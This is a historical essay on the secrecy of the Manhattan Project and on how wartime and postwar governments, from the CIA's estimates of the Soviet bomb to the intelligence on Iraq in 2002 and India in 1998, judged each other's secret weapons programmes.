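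Security officers investigated leaks from the project. The army's declassified history records more than 1,500 cases in which project information reached someone unauthorised, about 200 suspected cases of sabotage and about 100 of espionage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). In 1943 the officers learned that several Protestant ministers in the South were preaching that God's power was infinitely greater than "the devastating energy contained in minute quantities of Uranium 235". They traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Most of the other cases seem to have been careless talk, and the usual penalty was a reprimand and a reminder of the Espionage Act. The army's historians thought that people kept quiet mainly out of patriotism and loyalty to the men fighting.

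### Asking thirteen thousand newspapers to avoid uranium

The wartime Office of Censorship sent editors lists of subjects and asked them to avoid these, but it had no power to fine them. It could not ask them to avoid uranium without drawing their attention to it. For a long time the army preferred to say nothing, and the Office did not learn of the bomb project until 30 March 1943, according to *Beyond “Deadline”* (New York Review of Science Fiction, 2017).

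In April the British Ministry of Information let slip that saboteurs had blown up a heavy-water plant in Norway, and the New York Times reported that heavy water might provide a way to release atomic energy. This prompted Byron Price, director of the Office of Censorship, to send a confidential note on 28 June to 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station in the country. He asked them not to mention atomic energy, the splitting of atoms, the military use of heavy water or of cyclotrons (machines that accelerate particles), or any of nine substances. Uranium was second on the list, between polonium and ytterbium. Some of the other substances had so little to do with the bomb that they may have been included as camouflage.

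Price took a considerable risk. A German agent with a friend at any small-town weekly could have learned that the U.S. government was interested in uranium, although there is no sign that any agent did.

Most editors complied. Between Pearl Harbor and 1944 the New York Times used the phrase "uranium atom" only once, in a review of the year 1941. It mentioned a racehorse called Atom Smasher five times and actual atom smashers four times. But by September 1944 project staff had counted 77 violations. Price's small staff could not read 13,000 publications in advance, so they usually heard of a violation after it had appeared.

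Complete silence in the papers near the plants would have looked odd, so Groves let them print some ordinary news, provided it did not help readers work out the project's purpose or importance. At Hanford, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Media Censorship*, Colonel Franklin Matthias promised the newspapers the story when it broke if they did not report on the site before then. He kept his promise on the day of the Hiroshima bombing.

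### A forbidden city without uranium

*The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) ranks a Cleveland Press article as the worst newspaper leak. John Raper, a columnist for the paper, heard about Los Alamos while on holiday in New Mexico and published "Forbidden City" on 13 March 1944. He named the place, put its population at 5,000 to 6,000, described the guards, and identified Robert Oppenheimer as the man in charge. He also repeated local gossip that no mechanic was allowed to finish a piece of work and that people had heard tremendous explosions.

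Raper's informants had not guessed what the site was for. Some thought Oppenheimer was preparing poison gas in case Hitler used it first. Others thought the work was on a beam that would stop engines and bring down German planes, and they cited motorists whose cars had mysteriously died near the site. Raper asked whether anyone had heard this directly from a driver, but the stories always came from a friend of a friend.

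Groves kept other papers from picking up the article, and the Office of Censorship stopped *Time* from running a follow-up on atom smashing in the West. Groves also considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he found out that Raper was in his sixties.

An attentive spy could have inferred a lot from the article, because Oppenheimer was a theoretical physicist and so an odd choice to run a poison-gas factory. Groves worried more about a radio broadcast. His memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source*, describes a network newsreader who discussed the possibility of an atomic explosion while reading someone else's script. The newsreader was travelling and spoke from a small affiliated station, which apparently had not checked the script against the censorship rules. As far as Groves could discover, nobody paid the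 broadcast any particular attention.

In Chicago, two intelligence officers summoned Abe Krash, the editor of the student newspaper, because he had printed a profile of the physicist Arthur Compton. Krash later thought this preposterous, since anyone who went to lunch at the university's dining hall could see Fermi and Szilard there, and they had obviously come to Chicago to do physics.

### "Deadline"

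Price's note did not mention fiction. In August 1943 John W. Campbell, editor of *Astounding Science-Fiction*, wrote to one of his authors, Cleve Cartmill, about a story involving a super-bomb. Campbell had studied at MIT and followed everything in print about atomic energy. He told Cartmill it was "fact, not theory" that researchers had separated pounds of uranium-235. This was wrong, since Oak Ridge was still under construction and American laboratories had separated only minute samples.

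Cartmill's story, "Deadline", appeared in the March 1944 issue. An agent of the Seilla goes behind the lines of the Sixa ("Allies" and "Axis" spelled backwards) to destroy an atomic bomb, and he spends pages explaining how it works, often in Campbell's own words. Benford (1995) points out in *Old Legends* that the bomb described would not have worked, but that Cartmill correctly stressed isotope separation as the main problem. Edward Teller later recalled that physicists at Los Alamos talked about the story over lunch while a security officer took notes.

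On 8 March Arthur Riley, an agent of the army's Counter-Intelligence Corps, visited Campbell's office unannounced. Campbell lectured him on the long public history of atomic energy. Two of Campbell's acquaintances, an engineer and the writer Will Jenkins, separately told the investigators that everything in the story was public knowledge. The investigators also came across a "Lt. Azimoff" who had asked for some "atomic copper". He was the writer Isaac Asimov, a civilian chemist. In California another agent recorded the return addresses on Cartmill's mail and got his postman to question him about the story. Cartmill boasted that nobody had supplied him with the science, but when a third agent confronted him in May, he produced Campbell's letters.

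The intelligence division at Oak Ridge finally concluded that the facts might well be public, but that collecting them in one place was dangerous. Campbell received a stern letter telling him to comply with the code. What happened next is unclear. The New York Review of Science Fiction finds no more atomic war stories over the following year, but the April issue of the fan magazine Scientifictionist (1946) claims that Campbell talked the army out of a ban by arguing that a sudden end to such stories would tip off the enemy. The argument is a good one, but the fan magazine's account deserves some suspicion because it flatters Campbell and no record of his reply survives.

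"Deadline" became famous as a prophecy, but it was a poor warning sign because science-fiction writers wrote about atomic bombs whether or not anyone was building one. Bunk notes that Robert Heinlein's "Solution Unsatisfactory", about a secret project to make a weapon from uranium-235, appeared in May 1941, before the Manhattan Project existed. When one character in "Deadline" asks whether another has heard of U-235, the other replies, "Who hasn't?" Campbell's confident claim about pounds of uranium-235 was a guess, and a German reader would have had no reason to think otherwise.

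The army's reaction to one short story revealed more about the bomb project than the story did. Early in 1945, it seems, the novelist Philip Wylie wrote "The Paradise Crater", in which Nazis in Wyoming stockpile atomic bombs, and the editor of *Blue Book* sent it to Washington for approval. According to a single later account, which is unconfirmed, army intelligence put Wylie under house arrest and a major said he was prepared to kill Wylie to prevent a leak. The surviving paperwork is less dramatic. A note of 3 July 1945 in his agent's files records that the War Department objected to the story because the president of Harvard, James Conant, was "working on something similar". By then a literary agent in New York had learned from the people guarding the secret that a leading government scientist was working on something like an atomic bomb.

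### What Flerov noticed

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium occasionally undergoes fission without a neutron to set it off. After the German invasion, Flerov was training as an air force engineer when, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he came across some recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from them. He correctly concluded that Western physicists were working on a weapon and that their governments had classified the results.

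In 1942 Flerov wrote to Igor Kurchatov, his former superior in Leningrad, enclosing pages of calculations for a fast-neutron chain reaction and a sketch of a bomb. When he got no answer, he wrote to Stalin, warning that if the West built a bomb first, there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of having abandoned the work. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Ord dates the Soviet discovery of the missing names to 1940. Both dates may be right, since fission papers began to disappear from American journals that summer and more than one physicist could have noticed.

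Flerov's inference was strong because he knew what the journals should have contained. Physicists do not all lose interest in the same exciting subject at once. War work on radar could explain why some of them had stopped publishing, but not easily why the whole field had disappeared from the journals.

By contrast, the Soviet physicist V. A. Maslov had argued from what was still in print. His secret *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941), written in February 1941, cited recent research papers, most of them foreign, as evidence that a chain reaction in uranium-235 was possible, and urged its military use. This evidence showed that a bomb might be feasible, whereas Flerov's showed that somebody was trying to build one.

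Americans had a clue similar to Flerov's. In August 1941 the New York Times reported a complaint from John J. O'Neill, the president of the National Association of Science Writers, that government censorship had shut down discussion of uranium-235 and that "no scientist dares discuss what he is doing". Readers could have drawn the same conclusion as Flerov, and perhaps some did but had nobody to write to. Flerov is remembered because he was right, and nobody has kept a list of the scientists who saw sinister meaning in a gap in some other literature and were wrong.

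### What the spies delivered

The Soviet government already had the British conclusions, so it did not have to rely on Flerov's reasoning. Soviet intelligence had recruited John Cairncross at Cambridge, and he was now private secretary to a minister with access to secret files. In September 1941 he sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report. Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, had received the full report but filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Soviet officials therefore read the British findings at about the same time as American physicists, possibly a little earlier.

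Ord lists the main deliveries, drawing mostly on the historian Richard Rhodes. Several of them concerned implosion, which means squeezing a ball of plutonium with carefully shaped explosives. Los Alamos needed implosion because reactor-made plutonium contains an impurity that would set off the chain reaction too early in a simpler bomb.

| Date | Source | What Moscow learned |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | Cairncross | Summary of the MAUD report |
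| Early 1942 | Several | The United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb |
| March 1943 | Probably Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British project | Reactors could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium for a bomb |
| Spring 1943 | "Perseus", never identified | 237 summaries of secret American papers |
| October 1944 | Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos | The implosion bomb and how to purify plutonium |
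| February 1945 | Probably the British diplomat Donald Maclean | The Americans and British were buying up the world's uranium |
| September 1945 | David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos | The explosive lenses and the initiator that starts the reaction |
| October 1945 | Fuchs | A very detailed description of the implosion bomb |

Moscow began receiving details of the design before Hiroshima. Fuchs described the plutonium bomb to his courier, Harry Gold, in June 1945, and Hall's report was even earlier. The autumn dates probably reflect when the fullest versions reached the Soviet scientists.

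In 1944 Kurchatov, by then the head of the Soviet project, had about 3,000 pages of recent stolen material to review, and a later Soviet estimate put the total at 10,000. The spies seldom wanted money. The Soviet Union was an ally, and the United States was openly sending it vast amounts of equipment under the Lend-Lease programme. Soviet officers called the stolen papers "Super Lend-Lease" and flew them out from the same airfield as the Lend-Lease supplies. The Soviets also officially requested a kilogram of purified uranium. The Americans agreed, but deliberately sent impure metal.

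Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Rhodes favours two, mainly because Soviet physicists heard about plutonium in March 1943 and would otherwise have had to wait for the American announcements of August 1945. But learning about plutonium 29 months earlier did not mean they could build a bomb 29 months earlier. In 1943 the Soviet project had about 20 scientists, 30 support staff and only a couple of tonnes of uranium. Kurchatov estimated that the uranium Soviet troops later found in Germany brought the first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. For much of the war, Soviet physicists lacked the means to use everything they knew. One to two years seems a fair guess, and the lower figure is easier to defend.

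The Soviets took much less trouble to hide their own project. When the physicist Anatoli Alexandrov first visited its Moscow laboratory, he got lost and asked some children the way. One of them told him it was over the fence, "where they're making the atomic bomb".

### The evening at Farm Hall

Germany had a military uranium project by the spring of 1939, before any other country. In 1945 the Allies interned ten of its leading scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, where British intelligence had hidden microphones. The transcripts, which the British government released in 1992, record the scientists learning of the bombing of Hiroshima.

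A British officer told Otto Hahn about the bomb first, on the evening of 6 August. Hahn, who had discovered fission, was badly shaken. When he told the others at dinner, Werner Heisenberg, the most eminent physicist among them, did not believe it. Heisenberg asked whether the report had mentioned uranium and suggested that some American dilettante was bluffing. Hahn teased him that if the Americans had a uranium bomb, the Germans were all second-raters. The group accepted that the bomb was real only after the nine o'clock news on the BBC, and then argued late into the night about how anyone could have made it.

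Heisenberg's explanations that evening implied a critical mass of about a ton of uranium-235. He understood roughly how hard it was to separate isotopes, and he could not imagine a plant that could produce anywhere near that much. Bohr had been misled in 1939 by the same reasoning, which multiplied the amount of uranium-235 needed by the difficulty of separating it. A week later, in a lecture to his fellow internees, Heisenberg gave a much smaller and more accurate figure. Historians still disagree about whether he had ever calculated the critical mass properly during the war.

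That same night, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that the German physicists had failed because, on principle, they had not wanted to succeed. Hahn said he did not believe that. The remarks from the first hour are better evidence, because the men had not yet had time to think about how they would look afterwards, and because Heisenberg laughed at the idea of microphones when one of them raised it.

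German physicists were well placed to foresee the bomb. In July 1940 they realised that a reactor could make a new element fit for weapons. But they believed they were ahead of everyone else, so they judged the difficulty of the problem by their own lack of progress. Heisenberg was less well informed about the bomb than a Soviet official who knew little physics but had a copy of the MAUD summary.

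Japan's experts reasoned similarly. From 1941, the country had about 100 researchers working on the problem, but very little uranium. In 1943, a Japanese navy committee concluded that even the United States would probably not manage to build a bomb during the war. The physicist Yoshio Nishina, who led the army's project, had to fly to Hiroshima two days after the attack to establish from the damage what had caused it.

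### The secret that Hiroshima gave away

Much of what the spies stole was engineering, but Ord thinks one of the most important secrets was simply that an atomic bomb was feasible. In 1942 nobody knew the cost to within a factor of ten, or whether the work would take years or decades. Ord compares the decision to pursue a bomb to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays their bid but only the winner gets anything, because a government could spend a great deal and still end up with nothing.

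Suppose a government could afford to build an atomic bomb but gave it only a one-in-ten chance of working. On a simple expected-value calculation, it should start only if a working bomb would be worth more than ten times its cost. Once a bomb had exploded, success was almost certain, so the bomb only had to be worth more than it cost. The Soviet government enlarged its programme in 1942, after its spies reported that others were working on a bomb, and did so again on a much greater scale immediately after Hiroshima. The United States could have kept secret that a bomb would work only by never using one and hiding any test.

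Groves expected other things to leak once the scientists went home. He had commissioned Smyth to write an official account for publication, to draw a clear line between what the scientists could discuss and what would get them prosecuted. The government released the Smyth Report on 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima. It covered isotope separation, reactors and plutonium but left out implosion. It would have been very useful to a country starting from nothing. Soviet scientists already knew most of what it contained and used it mainly to check their spies' reports, which were not always reliable.

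Soviet readers did learn something from one sentence. The first release mentioned reactor poisoning, the build-up in a running reactor of fission products that absorb neutrons and can shut it down. This had stopped the first large reactor at Hanford in 1944, and the Americans had meant to withhold it. They cut the sentence from the second release, which drew attention to what had been one technical remark among hundreds. Within months Soviet readers had compared the two versions line by line, found the gap, and realized that the problem must be important.

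### How good was the secrecy?

Price called the bomb the "best-kept single secret of the war", but History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* contrasts this with Wellerstein's view that it was something of an open secret in Washington. Wellerstein judges the secrecy harshly, and argues that it kept Congress and the American public out of the discussion but failed to keep out Stalin. The Axis powers stayed ignorant largely because they had hardly any working intelligence network in the United States, and they missed leaks that anyone could have read. Groves did not get the total control he wanted, but he got just enough, with a good deal of luck.

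The Soviet evidence and the army's own statistics both support him. The army recorded fifteen hundred investigations of careless talk and a hundred of suspected espionage, yet Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass all worked at Los Alamos without anyone stopping them. The investigators were good at finding people who talked too much, but the damage came from a few who told only their couriers.

His case is less conclusive on Germany. Security did not have to be perfect to stop a weak opponent, and no capable German network ever tried to get in, so the war does not show how one would have fared. The Germans' belief that nobody else could be ahead of them may have protected the project as much as anything Groves did, though a single agent's report might have ended that belief.

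Wellerstein also describes the harm the secrecy did. Fewer than a dozen people considered how to use the bomb in wartime. The project began as a deterrent against a German weapon, and the target shifted to Japan with little debate. After the war, American policymakers put too much faith in their ability to keep guarding a single atomic "secret", though the most valuable part of it had already been front-page news around the world.

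The table sets out what each group could see before 6 August 1945 and what its members made of it.

| Observer | What they could see | What they inferred |
|---|---|---|
| American public | Articles on fission up to 1941, science fiction, then hardly any news about uranium; near the sites, guards and heavy traffic | Near Los Alamos, that the army had some scientific project; elsewhere, mostly nothing |
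| Congress | A project that took labour and materials and that officials refused to explain | Most members knew at best that something large was under way; a few leaders learned its purpose from officials |
| Workers | Their own tasks, and plants that took in far more than they sent out | That the work was important and secret; the great majority did not know it was a bomb |
| Germany | The open literature up to 1940, its own experiments, and American leaks that its agents missed | That nobody could build a bomb before the war ended |
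| Japan | The open literature and a small project of its own | That even the United States would probably not finish in time |
| Soviet Union | The open literature, the gap where it stopped, and thousands of pages of stolen documents | That the Americans and British were building a bomb, and in considerable detail how |

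## How well have governments judged each other's secret weapons programmes?

The Soviet Union followed the Manhattan Project through agents who worked inside it. Gordin notes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that after the war the Americans had to judge the Soviet bomb project without any agents on Soviet territory. They expected the bomb years later than it came. Governments have also overestimated their rivals' programmes. The United States raced against a German bomb that Germany had decided not to build, and it later went to war over Iraqi weapons that no longer existed.

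### The estimates of the Soviet bomb

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates first estimated in October 1946 that the Soviet Union would have a bomb some time between 1950 and 1953. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, finds that the office's later estimates became more precise and less accurate. In December 1947 the analysts doubted that the Soviets could have a bomb before 1953 and were almost certain that they could not have one before 1951. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest date and mid-1953 as the most probable. In a memorandum to President Truman that month, the CIA called the earlier date only "remotely possible".

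The CIA repeated these dates on 24 August 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August. On 20 September, three days before Truman announced the test, the CIA repeated the mid-1953 date, according to Burr (2009). The test came about ten months before the CIA's earliest date and just under four years before its most probable one.

The error of five years or more that some accounts report fits the forecasts of some prominent individuals, but not the CIA's.

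| Forecaster | Date of forecast | When the first Soviet bomb was expected |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, more likely 1965 |
| The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | About 1951 |
| CIA office | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| Arthur Compton | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| CIA office | July 1948 to September 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
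| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 |

Gordin points out that people with more access to secrets tended to predict a later date for the first Soviet bomb. Groves knew, as most commentators did not, that an Anglo-American trust he had set up controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and he knew how hard it had been to build the factories. Physicists who thought mainly about the physics came closer, but partly by luck, because ore and industry were in fact what slowed the Soviets down. Groves had not allowed for Stalin's power to put the bomb ahead of everything else in a ruined economy.

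Few forecasters specified whether they meant a reactor, a test or a usable stockpile, and many kept saying "five years" as the years passed. The CIA did specify a first Soviet bomb, but it left room for argument by giving two dates: mid-1950 as the earliest possible and mid-1953 as the most probable. In October 1949 its director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, used the earlier date when he told a congressional committee that the estimate had been off by a few months and that "I don't think we were taken by surprise." The committee's chairman then read out the 1953 date.

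### How the analysts arrived at 1953

The analysts had hoped to follow Soviet physics through published papers, but by March 1948 CIA officers in the field were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the country. So the analysts used the American project as a timetable. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had, at best, a small experimental reactor like the one Enrico Fermi had started in Chicago in December 1942. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from that reactor to a bomb, so the analysts added 31 months to June 1947 and called the result, January 1950, the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb.

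American experience was a remarkably good guide to the speed of the Soviet programme, although Steury thinks it was a poor guide to the timetable. The first Soviet reactor started up in Moscow on 25 December 1946, and the test followed 32 months later. Anyone who had known when the reactor started and copied the American schedule from that point would have predicted the test to within a few weeks. The analysts treated this schedule as the worst case and put the likely date years later because they believed the Soviets were short of uranium.

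They based this belief on pre-war geological surveys. American ore could contain 50 per cent uranium or more, while the Soviets often had to use ore with 1 or 2 per cent. Western governments had also restricted exports of equipment for processing the ore. But nobody had looked very hard for uranium before the war, since it had few uses. By 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that the analysts did not know about.

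The analysts did have evidence that something was wrong with their figures. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, volunteered that the factory had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviets. In *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, Lowenhaupt describes how he and his colleagues followed this up. They established that the Soviets wanted 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. The Soviets also wanted it so pure that the factory had to distil it. The analysts found no ordinary use of calcium that needed anything like this. An informant inside the factory supplied shipping papers for three railway wagons bound for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where captured and recruited German chemists were making uranium metal. An American laboratory confirmed that samples of the calcium were pure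 enough for making uranium metal.

That much calcium could produce about 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts estimated that the Soviets had about 500 tons of uranium oxide in hand and another 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground, enough for less than four years at that rate. Either the production figure or the ore figure was wrong, or the Soviets were building factories they could not supply. The June 1947 report acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but said the known ore could not support them and concluded that the programme was going badly. Lowenhaupt, who had worked on the problem, later called this "hubris".

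The calcium was an excellent warning sign, but the ore figure showed only how much uranium geologists had found. In 1948 the CIA admitted that it had underestimated the reserves. It raised its forecast of how many bombs the Soviets could make but did not change its predicted date for the first one.

### The wrong reactor

By July 1949 the Americans had better intelligence. In a covering note to that month's estimate, R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department called it the first in which reliable evidence supported what had been educated guesses. The evidence was that the Soviets had started to produce heavy water on a large scale. Arneson wrote that if they used only heavy water as a moderator, they could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. The main alternative was graphite, about which he said there were "not even low grade rumors".

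The plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor near Chelyabinsk, in the Urals. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, Igor Kurchatov had told Stalin in 1946 that his team had chosen graphite because it was quicker. The Americans had correctly detected a heavy-water programme, but it did not determine when the first bomb was ready. Arneson warned that they could not rule out a graphite reactor, and the estimated date of mid-1950 took account of signs that the Soviets had finished a plant for extracting plutonium.

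He also thought the estimates erred on the side of caution, because military planners wanted to be safe and the committee had assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably fast. In his note, he predicted that the Soviets would exhaust the uranium in Soviet-occupied Saxony in about a year. Uranium mining continued there and in neighbouring Thuringia until 1990.

### Who was looking

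The Office of Reports and Estimates produced about eighty estimates between 1946 and 1949 but devoted none to the Soviet bomb. It focused mostly on Berlin, Italy and the risk of a general war. It correctly judged that the Soviets were unlikely to attack the West, arguably the more important question. A month after the Soviet test, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence complained that estimates of the bomb programme had rested entirely on geological reasoning.

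The historian Vince Houghton argues that scientific intelligence is harder than counting tanks because analysts must judge what a country's scientists might do in future. In his book *The Nuclear Spies* he blames America's failure to foresee the Soviet bomb on organisation. Groves had run a centralised effort against Germany, and the government broke it up after the war. Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues, in *Book Review Roundtable*, find this unconvincing. The Americans learned the truth about Germany by invading it and questioning its physicists, which they could not do in the Soviet Union. Nancy Gallagher adds that several scientists and diplomats had said in 1945 that the Soviets could test a bomb by 1949. In her view, officials pushed such people out of the discussion for favouring international control of atomic energy, while Groves's slower forecast suited those who wanted to keep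 the American monopoly. If the effort had stayed centralised under Groves, it would presumably have produced the same slow forecast.

### Alert 112

The United States found out about the test because in 1947 it had begun building a system to detect one. An atomic explosion in the open air throws radioactive fragments of split nuclei high into the atmosphere, where wind carries them round the world. To catch these fragments, the Air Force put filter papers on weather planes that regularly flew downwind of Asia. By the end of August 1949 the system had raised 111 alerts, all from natural causes.

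On 3 September a plane flying from Japan to Alaska exposed a filter paper for three hours at 18,000 feet. Northrup and Rock, in an insiders' account for the CIA's journal, report a reading of 85 counts a minute, above the alert threshold of 50. The threshold had been 100 a month earlier, so this reading would not have triggered an alert then, although a second filter paper from the same plane gave 153. Repeated measurements in Alaska showed the radioactivity decaying as fresh fission products do. The staff in Washington still found this hard to believe, because a chart left over from Friday's briefing gave 1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

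But they could check, and the Air Force sent out more planes. By 16 September special flights had collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts a minute. The CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949), dated 9 September, told Truman that the radioactivity could have come from an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, the American plant at Hanford, which released gases, or waste or an accident at a Soviet plant. Chemists settled the question by measuring the proportions of different fission products, which decay at different rates and so show how long ago the fission took place. They dated the explosion to the last days of August, and meteorologists traced the air back to Soviet Asia. Plutonium in rainwater from Kodiak, Alaska, later further confirmed the finding.

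The forecast of a Soviet bomb in 1953 had made the detection system look premature. A panel of outside scientists had recommended cutting its budget, and by 16 September the Pentagon's research board had ordered a halt to further spending. The detection staff had to persuade the board's chairman to reverse the order. Even afterwards, Gallagher notes, the Secretary of Defense, Louis Johnson, at first refused to believe that the Soviets had a bomb.

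### The German bomb that nobody built

American and British physicists had good reasons to fear a German bomb in 1939, not least that fission was a German discovery. But in 1942 the German authorities decided against a full programme. German physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the labour and materials elsewhere. Heisenberg's team had still not got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction when the Americans captured him, so Steury is wrong to remark in passing that he was on the verge of building a bomb.

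The Allies did not know this and acted on their fears. They sent commandos and then 140 bombers against the Norwegian heavy-water plant, and American scientists drew up a plan to kidnap Heisenberg. Groves and other officials received information that Germany had no significant programme, but they repeatedly played it down. The Americans became confident that Germany was far behind only in late 1944, when Groves's Alsos Mission, a team of scientists and soldiers who followed the Allied armies, reached German laboratories and papers.

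Joshua Rovner, another contributor to the roundtable, argues that false alarms did little harm in this case, whereas missing a real German bomb could have been catastrophic. That is a fair defence of what officials did in 1942, but it leaves out the greatest harm, which is that the false alarm helped bring the atomic bomb into the world sooner. Fear of a German bomb was the main reason many of the scientists joined the Manhattan Project, and the project carried on at full speed when that fear turned out to be groundless.

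### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and Sputnik followed in October. American intelligence began to predict a large Soviet lead. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, recalls in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* that the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959. A lead that large might have let the Soviets destroy most American bombers on the ground.

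Satellites began photographing Soviet territory in August 1960, and in September 1961 a new assessment lowered the estimated Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. Ellsberg remembers the number of operational Soviet missiles as exactly four, when the United States had about forty.

The analysts were right that Soviet industry could build hundreds of missiles, but they wrongly assumed that the government would therefore choose to build them. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. A decade earlier, in 1949, analysts had underrated what the Soviets were able to do. More engineering knowledge would not have corrected the later error, because it concerned a decision by a few men in Moscow.

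### Iraq in 2002 and India in 1998

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than American analysts had believed. Many analysts resolved not to underestimate Saddam Hussein again. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies, stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. The nuclear judgement relied heavily on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, but specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were for ordinary rockets. The State Department's analysts agreed with the Department of Energy.

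The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. Inspectors who then searched the country found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and concluded that Iraq had abandoned its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its chemical weapons at about the same time. In 2005 a presidential commission concluded that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

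The United States failed to foresee India's 1998 nuclear test, even though the Bharatiya Janata Party had campaigned that year on a promise to bring nuclear weapons into India's arsenal. The party took office in March, and on 11 May India exploded three nuclear devices in the Rajasthan desert. American officials learned of the test from the Indian prime minister's announcement. An inquiry led by Admiral David Jeremiah found that analysts had not taken the party's promise seriously because they assumed the new government would weigh the consequences of a test as Americans would.

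Analysts had also lost their best source. In late 1995 American satellites had photographed India preparing a test at the same site, and the American ambassador had shown Indian officials a photograph to persuade them to stop. India did not carry out the test, but its engineers learned what the satellites could detect. In 1998 they worked largely at night and put their equipment back in its usual place by morning.

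### Wohlstetter, Betts and Handel

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the classic study of surprise attack, found that American officials had received plenty of signs of what Japan was planning in 1941. But these signs, which she called signals, had arrived among many more irrelevant or misleading reports, which she called noise. The signals stood out only afterwards, when people knew what to look for.

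The detection of the Soviet test fits her description well, with 111 false alerts before a true one. The Soviet scientific journals fit it too. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* recounts that they sat almost unused in the Library of Congress until two RAND researchers used them to show that the Soviets had begun atomic work during the war. Her account fits the calcium less well. Lowenhaupt's group did face noise, including half a dozen false destinations for the shipments and a long investigation of magnesium that led nowhere. But they identified the right signal, confirmed it several times and then overruled it, while the analysts working on Iraq mistook noise for a signal.

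Richard Betts, in "Analysis, War, and Decision" (1978), put more weight on disbelief. He argued that warnings usually reach somebody, but the recipients interpret them according to what they already expect, and better organisation can't remove the problem. This fits India closely, since the most important warning was a published election promise. It also fits the calcium case, although there it was the analysts who disbelieved. Betts usually found the worst failures among the political leaders who received the intelligence, but Truman had no accurate warning to reject.

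Betts also noted that the cures for missed warnings tend to cause false alarms. An agency that responds to a surprise by assuming the worst will be surprised less often but will raise more false alarms. Iraq is the clearest example, because analysts who had missed a real programme before 1991 later judged that it was still running when it had ended. The shock of the 1949 Soviet atomic test may have similarly inflated the missile estimates, though the Air Force had its own reasons for wanting the Soviet threat to look large.

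Michael Handel's article "Technological Surprise in War" (1987) concerns weapons that one side uses before the other has a defence. It argues that a new weapon gives an advantage only until the enemy develops countermeasures, so it must be ready in quantity at the right moment. None of the programmes discussed here produced a weapon that surprised anyone in battle, so Handel's theory cannot explain why analysts misjudged them, but it does help in judging how much their errors mattered. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951 and began producing them in quantity in 1953. The CIA's date was therefore nearly right as a forecast of a usable arsenal. But even before the Soviet Union had that arsenal, its first test helped to prompt a huge increase in American military spending and emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the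 South in 1950.

### When silence is evidence

American analysts drew opposite conclusions from a lack of evidence in 1949 and 2002 because they started from opposite beliefs. When they heard nothing about Soviet graphite in 1949, they leaned towards a later date for the first Soviet bomb. In 2002 they found few traces of Iraqi weapons and concluded that Iraq was hiding them well.

The more likely an observer was to hear of a programme if it existed, the more he can conclude from hearing nothing. Suppose an analyst in 1949 thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the Soviets had a graphite reactor. If his agency had a 90 per cent chance of picking up a rumour of such a reactor if it existed, hearing nothing should have lowered his estimate to about 9 per cent. If the agency had only a 20 per cent chance, which seems generous given that it had no agents in the country, his estimate should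 have fallen only to about 44 per cent. Georgy Flerov had been far better placed to notice a gap in the American journals. After 1995 analysts could learn very little from seeing an empty test site in Rajasthan, because India knew when the satellites would pass.

The same test applies to suspicious behaviour. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors for years, as he would have done if he had weapons. But he had reason to obstruct them even if he had none, because he wanted Iran to think he might have weapons and he feared that the inspectors were spying on his government.

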